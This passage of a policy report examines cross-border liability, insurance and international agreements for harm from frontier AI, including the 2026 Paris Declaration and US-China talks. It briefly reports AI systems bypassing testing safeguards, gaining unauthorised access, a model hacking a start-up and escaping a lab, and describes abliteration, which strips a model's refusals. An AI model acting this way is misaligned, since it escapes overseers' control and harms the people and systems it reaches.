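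Governments may also dislike the answer. The UN General Assembly requested the climate opinion without a vote, but when it endorsed the result on 20 May 2026, 141 states voted in favour, 8 voted against and 28 abstained (UN General Assembly, *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice*, 2026). One delegate called the court's approach an overreach into state sovereignty (IISD, *UN initiates follow up to ICJ opinion on climate change*, 2026). The campaign group Climate Rights International (2026) complained that major emitters were still resisting any process that could lead to compensation.

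An opinion on AI might also come late. The climate opinion came about 28 months after the Assembly requested it, and AI might become far more capable during a similar wait. The judges could allow for this by defining the duty in general terms, as they did for the climate, and leaving technical thresholds to bodies that can revise them.

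## Who pays when harm from AI crosses borders?

International courts mostly hear disputes between states. A person harmed by a foreign company's AI will usually have to sue the company under a country's ordinary liability law, which decides when one party must pay for harm to another.

### Compensation and deterrence

Liability law compensates victims. It also deters harm, because a company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them. A measure can do one without the other. For example, a public fund that compensated every victim of an AI accident wouldn't make any developer more careful.

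Fault-based liability requires the victim to prove that the company did not take reasonable care, while strict liability makes the company pay for the harm it causes even if it was careful. The American legal scholar Gabriel Weil illustrates the limits of the fault rule in *Your AI Breaks It?* with a road accident. A court will ask whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether he needed such a large car. Similarly, a developer that ran all the usual tests would probably escape liability, even if it should not have released the model at all. Weil wants courts to apply strict liability to frontier AI, as American law already does to blasting with dynamite and keeping tigers.

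Geistfeld (2026) argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability could also hurt the people it is meant to protect, because it could greatly raise what they pay to insure against injury. In his view, they would be worse off unless the extra safety was worth more than the added cost. If people bear that cost through the price of AI products, this objection is weaker for a bystander in another country who never bought one.

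### Where a cross-border claim can fail

*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) gives the example of a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an open American model, such as one of Meta's. If a patient in a neighbouring country follows the chatbot's advice and becomes seriously ill, the patient first has to work out who is responsible. The company that runs the chatbot is the obvious defendant, but it may be too small to pay. Meta could pay, but it is legally unsettled whether the maker of a model is responsible for what others build on it.

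The patient then has to prove that the advice led to the illness and, to win against Meta, that the mistake came from the original model rather than from the company's changes to it. The companies hold most of the evidence, and the chatbot may behave differently by the time an expert examines it.

The patient must then choose a court. A court at home may have no authority over a foreign company, while suing abroad is expensive and the patient may not know the law there. Even a simple dispute can fail because of such questions. Tran mentions an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI because ChatGPT had falsely implicated him in a bribery scandal, but the claim never went ahead.

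Finally, the patient has to collect the money. If the patient wins at home but the company owns nothing there, a foreign court has to agree to enforce the judgment. Weil suggests treaties in which countries promise to enforce one another's liability judgments.

If a valid claim has a 70% chance of getting past each of these four obstacles, it has only a 24% chance of getting past them all (0.7⁴). Even if the chance at each were 90%, about a third of valid claims would fail. A company that knows this can expect to pay for only part of the harm it does abroad.

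### European law in December 2026

The European Union has tried to make proof easier. The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have let courts order AI providers to hand over evidence and, under certain conditions, presume that the provider's fault had caused the harm, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*. One committee of the European Parliament called the directive premature and unnecessary. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in October 2025 because it expected no agreement, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025).

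The revised Product Liability Directive, a broader law, survived. It makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products regardless of fault, and it now expressly covers software and AI. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. As the deadline approached, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* listed only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as having done so, while twelve other countries had drafts.

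The directive helps with several of the patient's problems. Linklaters' *The Product Liability Directive* lists new rights to see evidence, and presumptions that a product was defective or that the defect caused the harm. Importers and distributors can also be liable, so a victim may be able to sue someone with property in Europe even if the developer has none there.

But the directive only covers harm from defective products. If criminals get round a model's safeguards and use it to attack a hospital, the developer can argue that the safeguards were as good as anyone could reasonably expect. The directive also exempts open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Only individuals can claim, so the hospital would need some other law, and the directive probably wouldn't help the patient in Southeast Asia either.

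### Different remedies for different risks

Tran argues that cross-border harm is a normal result of how companies make AI, since they may collect data in one country, train a model in a second and sell products based on it in fifty more. Most policy aims to prevent such harm. Tran thinks that governments also need to decide what happens after it occurs, and that national liability law is increasingly inadequate for this.

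To match risks with remedies, Tran adopts a scheme by the political scientist Louis Pauly. It sorts risks by how complex they are and how quickly somebody has to respond:

| Kind of risk | Example | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Simple and fast | An injury with a known victim and a measurable loss | Private insurance, with the state regulating the market |
| Simple and slow | A nuclear accident | Private insurance first, then national funds, then several states together |
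| Complex and fast | A global financial crisis | Emergency action by governments, partly through the International Monetary Fund (IMF) |
| Complex and slow | Environmental decline | Long-term cooperation, which governments and companies tend to neglect |

AI can cause several kinds of harm at once. Losses from chatbots' false answers are simple and fast, and insurers already sell cover for them. An AI-enabled attack on power grids would be complex and fast, while a gradual loss of reliable public information would be complex and slow. Tran therefore expects that harm from AI will need several layers of remedies.

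For individual injuries in countries with weak courts or little insurance, Tran points to the Covid-19 vaccine schemes run by Covax, the WHO and the UN children's agency. These paid people with serious side effects without making them prove fault. But governments wanted everyone vaccinated, whereas AI companies mostly develop models for profit. If the public paid for AI accidents, the companies would keep the gains and have less reason to be careful. Tran finds public money easier to justify when a government helped develop the system or uses it.

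The scheme shows why a single global fund would not be enough but is less helpful on who should pay. The IMF lends to governments, which must repay it, and does not compensate people who have lost their savings. A fault may also change category during a legal dispute. For example, one hospital's faulty AI model is a simple problem until a hundred other hospitals turn out to use it. Tran deliberately does not propose an institution.

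### Nuclear power

The nuclear conventions remove most of the obstacles that defeat cross-border claims. Under the Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963, the operator of a reactor is strictly liable for an accident, even if a supplier's faulty part caused it. This rule, known as channelling, means victims know whom to sue. Claims generally go to the courts of the country where the accident happened. The operator must carry insurance, and its liability is limited in amount and time.

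Nuclear operators under the Paris Convention have been liable for at least €700 million since January 2022, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *New treaties to strengthen rights of people affected by nuclear accidents* (2021). Tran describes two further layers of funding: €500 million from the country concerned and €300 million from the member states jointly. The total is €1.5 billion.

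Trout, in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), proposes something similar for AI. Developers of frontier models would be strictly and exclusively liable for defined "Critical AI Occurrences", up to a cap, and would have to carry insurance. The cap would be well above what a developer could pay without insurance, so victims would get more than they would from a bankrupt developer with unlimited liability. Weil objects that a cap makes sense only if the main purpose is compensation, because a developer has no financial reason to prevent harm beyond the cap.

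Channelling liability to one party is also harder for AI. A reactor has one operator, which controls the site. With AI, the developer, the company that adapts the model and the business that uses it may all contribute to an accident. A developer held solely liable could usually pay, but it cannot supervise a model whose weights it has published. Holding the user liable could ruin a small clinic for a mistake it had no means of detecting. Some countries would also stay out of an AI liability treaty, as China has stayed out of both nuclear liability conventions.

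### Oil tankers

The oil regime also pays victims when the polluter can't. Under the treaties described in IOPC Funds' *Liability and Compensation for Oil Pollution Damage* (2025), a shipowner is strictly liable for a spill up to a limit that depends on the ship's size. Any tanker carrying more than 2,000 tons of oil must have insurance and keep the certificate on board, and victims can claim directly from the insurer.

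If that is not enough, an international fund adds money, up to a total of 203 million special drawing rights (SDR), the IMF's unit of account. A supplementary fund raises the total to 750 million SDR, or about $1 billion, for the states that have joined it. The money comes from companies that receive over 150,000 tonnes of oil a year by sea. More than 120 states belong to the main fund, and by 2025 the funds had paid about $1 billion for nearly 160 incidents.

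An AI fund could similarly charge the largest buyers of computing power. It could pay victims even if the developer was bankrupt or impossible to identify. Governments could also require proof of insurance before a model is sold in their market, much as ports check a tanker's certificate. But the oil funds have paid only about $6 million per incident on average, so we can learn little from their record about disasters thousands of times larger.

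Under the oil treaty, a shipowner pays nothing if someone else deliberately caused all the damage. If an AI treaty made the same exception, a developer could escape liability for most cyberattacks and biological attacks. The nuclear conventions hold an operator liable even if terrorists attacked the plant, which gives operators a strong reason to guard it. This is the better model for a developer whose safeguards are meant to stop criminals.

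### Satellites

Under the 1972 space liability convention, the state that launches a satellite is "absolutely liable" for damage the satellite causes on the ground. This standard is stricter than due diligence, because the state must pay even if it took every reasonable precaution.

The Soviet satellite Cosmos 954, which carried a nuclear reactor, broke up over northern Canada in January 1978 and scattered radioactive debris. Soldiers and scientists searched for the debris until October. The clean-up cost nearly 14 million Canadian dollars, but Canada claimed only about 6 million, leaving out what it would have spent on staff and equipment anyway (Schwartz and Berlin, 1982, *After the Fall*). In April 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay 3 million, half the claim and about a fifth of the cost, without expressly admitting liability.

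It was also an unusually easy case. The Soviet Union had told the UN about the launch and acknowledged that the debris was its own, and one fragment had Cyrillic writing on it, according to Canada's statement of claim in JAXA's *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981). Even so, Canada waited more than three years for a partial payment.

Under a similar rule for AI, victims would not have to sue a foreign company, and a government can pay far more than most developers. The rule would also give the United States and China a financial reason to supervise their own companies. But both countries would have to accept it first, and someone would have to trace the harm to a particular model, which is difficult because malicious code seldom contains proof of which model wrote it. A small state might also get less than Canada did, because Canada's payment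 was negotiated rather than set by a court.

### Why liability is a weak deterrent to catastrophe

Suppose a firm worth $50 billion runs a 0.1% risk each year of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $1 billion a year. But the firm cannot lose more than it is worth, so its expected loss is 0.1% of $50 billion, or $50 million a year. Even if every claim succeeds, liability gives the firm only 5% of the right incentive to prevent the harm. If claims have a 24% chance of success, as in the earlier example, the figure falls to 1.2%.

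Now suppose a safeguard costs $100 million a year and halves the probability of the disaster. It would prevent $500 million of expected harm a year, so society should want it. The firm's own expected losses would fall by only $25 million a year, so it has no financial reason to buy the safeguard. A safeguard that instead halved the size of the disaster, to $500 billion, would save the firm nothing, because the firm would be bankrupt either way.

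Lawyers call a firm judgment-proof when it cannot pay the damages it owes. The problem is worst among small companies, which may also be the least careful. Trout (2025) notes in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that companies such as Alphabet and Microsoft are worth trillions of dollars and could easily pay $20 billion in damages, while several AI start-ups probably could not have done so on their 2025 finances. But a rich company can reduce its exposure by putting a risky business into a subsidiary with few assets.

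Companies have reasons for caution besides liability. Founders may dread losing the company, and managers may fear prison or disgrace. But Trout expects founders of young technology companies to be overconfident, and competition for customers pushes them to be less cautious.

### Insurance and shared liability

Compulsory insurance would make more money available to pay court judgments. Weil (2026) argues in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that it would also produce better safety checks. An auditor chosen and paid by the developer has a reason to be lenient, whereas an insurer loses money if it underestimates the risk. In 1894, American fire insurers backed a laboratory to test electrical equipment because they had to pay when buildings burned. It became Underwriters Laboratories, whose safety mark is now on billions of products.

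Insurance can also make a company less careful, since somebody else pays for its accidents. Insurers counter this by inspecting customers, charging riskier ones more and leaving some losses for the customer to bear. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, thinks the best arrangement would be a single specialised insurer, ideally owned by the developers, that covered only catastrophic risks. Governments would probably have to require it. Existing policies almost always exclude war-like acts, radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, which leaves the economy "largely uninsured" against an AI catastrophe.

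The amount of insurance available is also limited. Trout estimates that any company can insure at most about $20 billion. Weil concedes that when a disaster is too large for an insurer to cover, the insurer has no more at stake than an auditor. Catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if a defined disaster happens, could bring in other capital. In *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, Reti and Weil (2026) estimate that five large developers could initially support $350 million to $500 million of these bonds.

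Friedman (2025), in *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, suggests that frontier companies should jointly pay for any catastrophe that one of them cannot afford. The riskier companies would pay larger shares. With five companies worth $50 billion each, there would be up to $250 billion for victims:

| Source of money | Maximum | Share of a $1 trillion loss |
|---|---|---|
| Five developers together | $250 billion | 25% |
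| One developer with $20 billion of insurance | $70 billion | 7% |
| One developer alone | $50 billion | 5% |
| A fund as large as the Paris nuclear scheme | about $1.7 billion | 0.17% |
| A fund as large as the supplementary oil scheme | about $1 billion | 0.1% |
| The first AI catastrophe bonds | $0.5 billion | 0.05% |

The $250 billion figure is optimistic, because a disaster that bankrupted one AI company would probably also wipe out much of the others' value. Even with the cost shared, the company at fault can lose at most $50 billion. The extra pressure would come from the other four, which would face an expected loss of $200 million a year from this company's risk and so have a reason to watch it. They would need access to one another's secrets to do this well, and a developer in a country outside the scheme would neither contribute nor give them that access.

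### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil has another answer to the problem of judgment-proof firms, which could not pay the damages for a catastrophe. When an AI system does limited harm in an incident that could easily have become a catastrophe, he wants courts to make the developer pay for the risk as well as the harm. The developer would still be solvent at that point, so the threat of damages would be credible.

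The proposal depends on how many near misses happen for each catastrophe. If the firm in the example has 100, its chance of a near miss is 10% a year, and damages of $10 billion each time would make it bear the full $1 billion a year on average. If it has only 10, the damages for each near miss would have to be $100 billion, twice what the firm is worth. The method therefore needs at least 20 near misses per catastrophe to work for this firm, and nobody knows the true ratio. An AI system that hid its dangerous behaviour until it could do great damage might produce no near misses at all.

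Trout adds in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) that American courts have never used punitive damages this way and that doing so may violate the constitutional right to due process. Judges and juries would also have to estimate the size of a disaster that did not happen, so the awards might teach companies little about which precautions to take. Cross-border cases are harder still because some countries, including Japan, refuse to enforce foreign punitive damages.

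Compensation can rebuild a power station or replace stolen savings, but it cannot bring back a million dead. After human extinction there would be nobody to sue or compensate, and Trout points out that governments, too, are judgment-proof against such a risk. Liability can help with irreversible catastrophes only if it changes what developers do beforehand, and it has a weak effect on a firm whose losses cannot exceed 5% of the harm it might cause.

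## What international rules for AI exist, and why does no treaty bind the leading developers?

Liability law mostly applies after harm has occurred and often fails across borders. Governments could instead agree on rules in advance, and since 2023 they have signed many statements on AI, but nearly all are soft law, which is not legally binding. The main binding treaty leaves out much of what frontier developers do, and neither the United States nor China has ratified it.

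### What governments have agreed so far

| Instrument | Date | Who takes part | Legal force | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | None | Signed | Signed |
| Council of Europe AI convention | Open for signature since September 2024 | European and other states | Binds states that ratify it | Signed, not ratified | No |
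| World AI Cooperation Organization | Proposed July 2025 | States that join China's initiative | Forum for cooperation | No | Founder |
| UN scientific panel on AI | Created August 2025 | 40 experts | Advisory | Has members, but opposed the appointments | Has members |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | First session July 2026 | Open to all UN members | None | Open to it | Open to it |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | September 2026 | Leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission | None | No | No |
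| US-China AI dialogue and incident channel | Agreed September 2026 | The two governments | Political commitment | Yes | Yes |
| Paris Declaration | November 2026 | Nine states and nine companies | None | No | No |

The United States and China have both joined only texts that require little of them. The Bletchley Declaration, from the first AI safety summit, recognised that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm but created no duties. At a later summit in Paris in February 2025, China signed a non-binding statement on inclusive AI, but the United States refused to sign it.

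The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union, and countries outside the Council can join its AI convention. Parties must keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and must offer remedies to people whose rights it violates. The convention enters into force after five ratifications, at least three of them from Council members, so it can take effect without ratification by any country that has a leading developer.

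Even if the United States ratified the convention, little would change for frontier developers. The full duties apply to public authorities, but a state may choose either to apply them to private companies or to address the risks from those companies in another way. The convention does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to national security. It also exempts research on unreleased systems unless the testing could interfere with human rights. It is therefore unclear whether the convention would cover a model that escaped from a company's laboratory.

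The UN General Assembly created its scientific panel and the Global Dialogue together. The panel can warn governments, as it did in July 2026, but cannot require them to do anything. The United States was one of only two countries to vote against appointing the panel's 40 experts in February 2026. The Global Dialogue gives every member state a chance to speak, including the many with no AI industry, but it does not negotiate binding rules.

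China proposed its own international AI organisation in July 2025, with headquarters in Shanghai. A year later, Xi Jinping called for shared governance rules and technical standards at a conference there, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The organisation could help poorer countries obtain AI and training. But it cannot make American companies follow its standards, and other governments may suspect that the standards would favour Chinese companies.

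The most ambitious of the recent texts is *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Its signatories note that AI systems have recently bypassed testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. They want companies to accept mandatory testing before release and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. Such a body would fill several of the gaps that Rhodes and Kemp found in 2019, but the leaders promise only to explore the idea, and they set no date.

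None of the 20 signatory countries has a frontier developer on the scale of those in the United States or China. Those two countries have about 90% of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, so the signatories combined have at most about 10%.

### Did the United States and China meet in November?

The US and Chinese governments held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, then none for more than two years (Xiao, 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to resume talks, according to Xinhua (2026, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*).

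They met again in Washington in September. Before the meeting, Trump said that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Both governments nevertheless issued statements announcing a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, which is to meet in November, as Associated Press' *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" because Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a term for AI.

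An incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's model escaped during a test and disabled a Chinese hospital network, officials in Beijing might take the disruption for an attack by the US government. A prompt warning from Washington, with technical details, would give them a reason to believe it was an accident and would help them contain the model.

But the governments have not said when they would use the channel. It is unclear which incidents would qualify and what each side would have to disclose, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, later said that the two countries would also share testing methods through the dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Two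 days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the governments still had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that they favoured "minimum guardrails" for AI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry said both leaders called for cooperation, but EconoTimes notes that its account describes no specific safety mechanism. No clear public record shows that the dialogue's own working session took place.

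Bessent announced a more definite result the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved. This goes further than a November 2024 agreement, in which Xi and President Biden said that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but it is vaguer. An officer who approved hundreds of AI-generated targets in an afternoon would be "involved", and the anonymous account from Gaza suggests that such approval might mean little. More than a week later, neither side had explained how the pledge would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

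At the Shenzhen summit on 19 November, Trump and Xi also agreed on a joint text with Vladimir Putin. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) promises dialogue on nuclear risks but does not mention AI. The three leaders stressed "the principle of state consent" in a passage warning international courts not to abuse their jurisdiction. Governments with that view will be reluctant to let an international AI body overrule them. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that Putin said the declaration would not force countries to comply.

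Some analysts favor modest talks. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) recommend that the two countries exchange technical practices on shared dangers such as cyberattacks and weapons misuse. They would exclude export controls, open-source policy and access to American models from the talks, and would send technical experts along with senior officials, a lesson they draw from the stalled Geneva meeting. Such talks are more likely to survive a dispute over trade or Taiwan, but they would not limit the pace of AI development. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, but still built tens of thousands more nuclear weapons.

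### What the Paris signatories promised

President Macron of France hosted a meeting on AI safety at the Élysée Palace on 9 November 2026. The result, which the French call the Paris Call, appears in full in *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). Its promises vary a great deal in how easily an outsider could tell whether somebody had broken them:

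| Subject | Who promises | What they promise | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Developers | Mechanisms to stop a model, including in training and internal use | Covers only operations "within their control" |
| Disclosure | Developers | To reveal capabilities, limitations and known risks | No deadline or level of detail |
| Test results | All signatories | To publish findings in a standard format | Covers only "non-sensitive" findings |
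| Whistleblowers | Governments | Secure and confidential channels without retaliation | Covers systemic risks, on reasonable grounds |
| Outside testing | Developers | To support independent evaluators | Only "where appropriate" and consistent with existing practice |
| Incident reports | All signatories | To explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help | No duty to report anything |
| Liability | Governments | To recognise that the law should settle who is responsible, including across borders | No rule on who pays |

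The promise on shutdown is the most useful. It covers models that a company trains or uses internally, whereas many national laws apply only when a company offers a model to others. An inspector could ask a developer to demonstrate the shutdown mechanism, but nobody is responsible for doing so. The mechanism also cannot shut down copies of a model whose weights are public. Developers acknowledge the danger of "abliteration", a way of editing a model so that it no longer refuses harmful requests, but do not say what they will do about it.

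The promise to comply strictly with safety standards covers only those that "competent national authorities" establish or recognise. It commits a company to very little if its country has no such standards, and companies in countries with strict rules already had to obey them.

The nine states are Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral AI. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) instead lists six states and ten companies, including Sakana AI, which does not appear in the Dutch text. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign, although Bessent took part in the discussion. No Chinese company is on either list.

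CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration has no means of enforcement, and Stanciuc points out that it contains no shared limits on risk. The criticism is accurate, because the signatories named no capability that would oblige them to stop, no inspector who could check them, and no penalty. They also set no date for the common evaluation framework.

Still, the companies' signatures matter more than most of the states', because OpenAI and Anthropic build some of the most capable models and the governments that signed have little authority over either company. Voluntary promises can also become law later. Several developers had published safety frameworks before California required them, which made it harder for those companies to argue that the requirement was impossible to meet. But competition weakens voluntary promises, because outside testing that delayed a release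 from OpenAI or Anthropic by two months would not delay Google's.

### The stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma

Governments face the same problem as the companies. Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose, helps explain why two countries might race even if both fear a catastrophe. Suppose each can restrain its AI development, for instance by delaying models until they pass agreed tests, or race ahead. The numbers are one country's payoffs on an arbitrary scale, and its rival faces the same choice:

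| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 or 5 | 2 |

If racing alone pays 3, the countries are in a stag hunt, named after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if none of them runs off after a hare. Joint restraint is the best outcome for both, but restraint is risky. If p is the probability that the rival restrains, restraint pays 4p on average and racing pays 3p + 2(1 − p), which is 2 + p. Restraint is therefore better when

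4p > 2 + p, or p > 2/3

A government that sincerely wants joint restraint will still race if it is only 60% confident in its rival.

If racing alone is worth 5, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. The expected value of racing is then 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p, which is more than the 4p expected from not racing, whatever the value of p. Each country therefore races even if it is certain that the other will not, and both end up with 2 when they could have had 4.

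In the stag hunt, inspections or shared test results that raised confidence in a rival's restraint from 60% to 70% would be enough to change the decision. Better defences against a rival's AI would also be enough if they raised the payoff for restraint alone from 0 to 1, because the necessary confidence would then fall from two thirds to one half. Reassurance does not help in the prisoner's dilemma, where an agreement has to change the payoffs. A penalty such as losing access to foreign markets would turn the dilemma into a stag hunt if it reduced a lone racer's payoff from 5 to 3.

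More rivals make restraint harder even in a stag hunt, if one racer is enough to spoil the result. If a country has four rivals, each with an independent 90% chance of restraint, the chance that all four restrain themselves is 0.9⁴, or 65.6%, which is just below the threshold. Cheap copying of frontier models adds possible racers, so it can damage cooperation even between governments that trust one another fairly well.

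Restraint is easier to sustain when the game repeats. Suppose the countries play the prisoner's dilemma every year, and if one country races, the others race in every later year. Let w be the weight a government gives to each year compared with the year before. Permanent restraint is worth 4/(1 − w), while racing now is worth 5 + 2w/(1 − w), so restraint is better if w is above one third. Most governments would meet that condition in an ordinary trade dispute. But if a government believes that whoever wins the AI race will stay ahead permanently, it expects no later rounds in which the loser could retaliate, so w is close to zero and racing is worth more.

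### Which game are they playing?

Officials' behaviour does not show whether countries face a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres. A country would do that in a prisoner's dilemma, but also in a stag hunt if it doubted that its rival would cooperate.

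Calls for cooperation are weak evidence too. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) describes Xi's repeated calls for coordination to keep AI under human control and Trump's resistance to global rules. But in both games, a country gains from its rival's restraint whatever it plans to do itself, and a country that is behind has a particular interest in persuading the country ahead to slow down. Xi may well be sincere, but he would have reason to make the same calls even if he were not.

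American statements are a little more informative, because they are less convenient for diplomacy. Bessent told CNBC that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. That implies a high payoff for being ahead alone, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Berkowitz similarly reports that Trump thinks the main thing in the AI race is to beat China.

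Some of Trump's remarks fit a third game, which game theorists call deadlock. If he wants to leave AI "exactly where it is" and thinks rules would mainly stifle it, he may rate joint restraint below a joint race, say at 1 instead of 4. Neither reassurance nor penalties for cheating would then produce a treaty, because the government would not want what the treaty would achieve. Only a change in its view of the danger, or a change of government, would help.

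The countries' incentives may also differ by subject. A war started by a software error harms both sides, and a general gains little from removing the last human from a major decision. Keeping a human involved therefore looks like a stag hunt, a game in which each side does best by cooperating if the other does too. This may explain why the two leaders could agree on human involvement while the chip dispute continued. The countries would give up far more by limiting the training of more capable models, so such a limit would be harder to agree on.

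This analysis treats each country as a single player with fixed aims, but companies lobby, ministries disagree and elections change the payoffs. The payoffs are also invented. A government that thought a joint race would probably end in catastrophe would value it far below 2. If it valued a joint race at 0, the same as restraint alone, restraint in the stag hunt would be at least as good as racing, however little it trusted the other side. Better evidence about the risk can therefore partly substitute for trust.

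### Would a crisis open the way?

Chatham House doubts that European AI rules are spreading abroad. In March 2026 it argued that only a crisis may open the way to serious international rules. In game-theory terms, governments would learn from a disaster that racing each other is worse than they had thought. Past crises have sometimes led to international rules, but only under certain conditions.

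The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet Union did not admit it publicly until two days later, after a Swedish power station had detected the radiation. States adopted two binding conventions at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) exactly five months after the explosion, which is very fast for a treaty. One requires a country to give early notice of an accident that could spread radiation across borders, and the other provides for emergency assistance.

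The negotiators could move that quickly because the IAEA, founded in 1957, had already published guidelines on assistance and on reporting accidents in 1984 and 1985, though few governments had shown much interest in making them binding. Rules on reactor safety took much longer. States adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety only in 1994, and it relies on countries reviewing one another's reports, without penalties.

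The 2008 financial crisis led to new international standards without a treaty. The leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, met for the first time two months after the bank Lehman Brothers failed. In 2009 they set up the Financial Stability Board to watch for dangers to the whole financial system. In 2010 bank regulators agreed on Basel III, which raised the minimum for a bank's safest capital from 2% of its risk-weighted assets to 4.5%, plus a buffer of 2.5%. National authorities turned the standards into domestic law, though several repeatedly delayed the last parts. Here too, an existing body did most of the drafting, in this case the Basel Committee, which dates from 1974.

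Covid-19 shows that a severe crisis does not always produce rules quickly. It killed far more people than Chernobyl, but negotiators needed more than three years to finish a pandemic agreement, and in the meantime governments argued about who was to blame. A crisis seems to produce rules quickly when a competent institution already has a draft and the most powerful states want the result.

AI has had some minor incidents that served as warnings, such as when an unreleased OpenAI model hacked a start-up in July 2026. Partly in response, governments had held a Security Council meeting on AI, published the Call and signed the Paris Declaration by late November. So far the response has been soft law, and the two leading powers have agreed only on the outline of a warning channel. After Chernobyl, states likewise agreed to notify each other of accidents long before they agreed on safety rules.

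A severe AI incident might be harder to learn from than the reactor explosion, whose source was obvious and whose radiation could be traced. It may be impossible to trace a cyberattack to a particular model, and the two powers could blame each other and race harder. Harm that accumulates slowly may never produce an event that forces leaders to meet.

The greatest objection to waiting for a crisis is that the first one may be irreversible. Let q be the chance that a given crisis is irreversible, and t the chance that a survivable one leads to an effective treaty, which then prevents further crises. If these chances stay the same each time, the probability that an irreversible crisis comes before a treaty is

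q / (q + (1 − q)t)

If 10% of crises are irreversible and half of the others lead to a treaty, the probability that an irreversible crisis comes before a treaty is 18%. If only a fifth of the others lead to a treaty, the probability is 36%. If a well-prepared draft raises that share to nine in ten, it is 11%. These inputs are invented, but the calculation shows that preparation can prevent the world from needing a second or third crisis to get a treaty. Preparation cannot bring the probability below 10%, because the first crisis may be irreversible.

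Even a fast treaty may come too late. At the pace the UN panel reported, the length of software tasks that AI can complete would grow by a factor of 1.6 to 2.4 in the five months that the Chernobyl conventions took. It would double at least 13 times in the eight years that passed before the Convention on Nuclear Safety. Chatham House may be right about what would move governments, and that is a reason to write the drafts and build the institutions now.

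### Do overlapping forums help?

The present arrangements illustrate the fragmentation that Rhodes and Kemp described. On the lists published at the time, 24 countries signed either the Call or the Paris Declaration, but only five signed both: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway. France, Japan and Britain were not on the Call's original list, and Germany, Singapore and South Africa were not on the declaration's.

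Several small forums have advantages over one large one. If the United States blocks a proposal at the UN, other countries can pursue it elsewhere. A group of nine can agree on a common format for test results sooner than 193 UN members, and other countries can adopt the format later if it works. Forums can also build on one another. The Paris signatories cite the Call, the Security Council meeting, earlier G7 work and the commitments companies made in Seoul in 2024. They also want to use an existing network of government AI testing bodies, which could help different forums use the same methods.

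The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, began with a small group. Only 24 countries and the European Community signed it in 1987, and almost every country has since joined. But the small group included the main polluters. The United States was among the first signatories, and the protocol could not take effect until countries responsible for two thirds of world consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals had ratified it. A small group on AI without the United States or China can try out methods, but it cannot control most of the risk.

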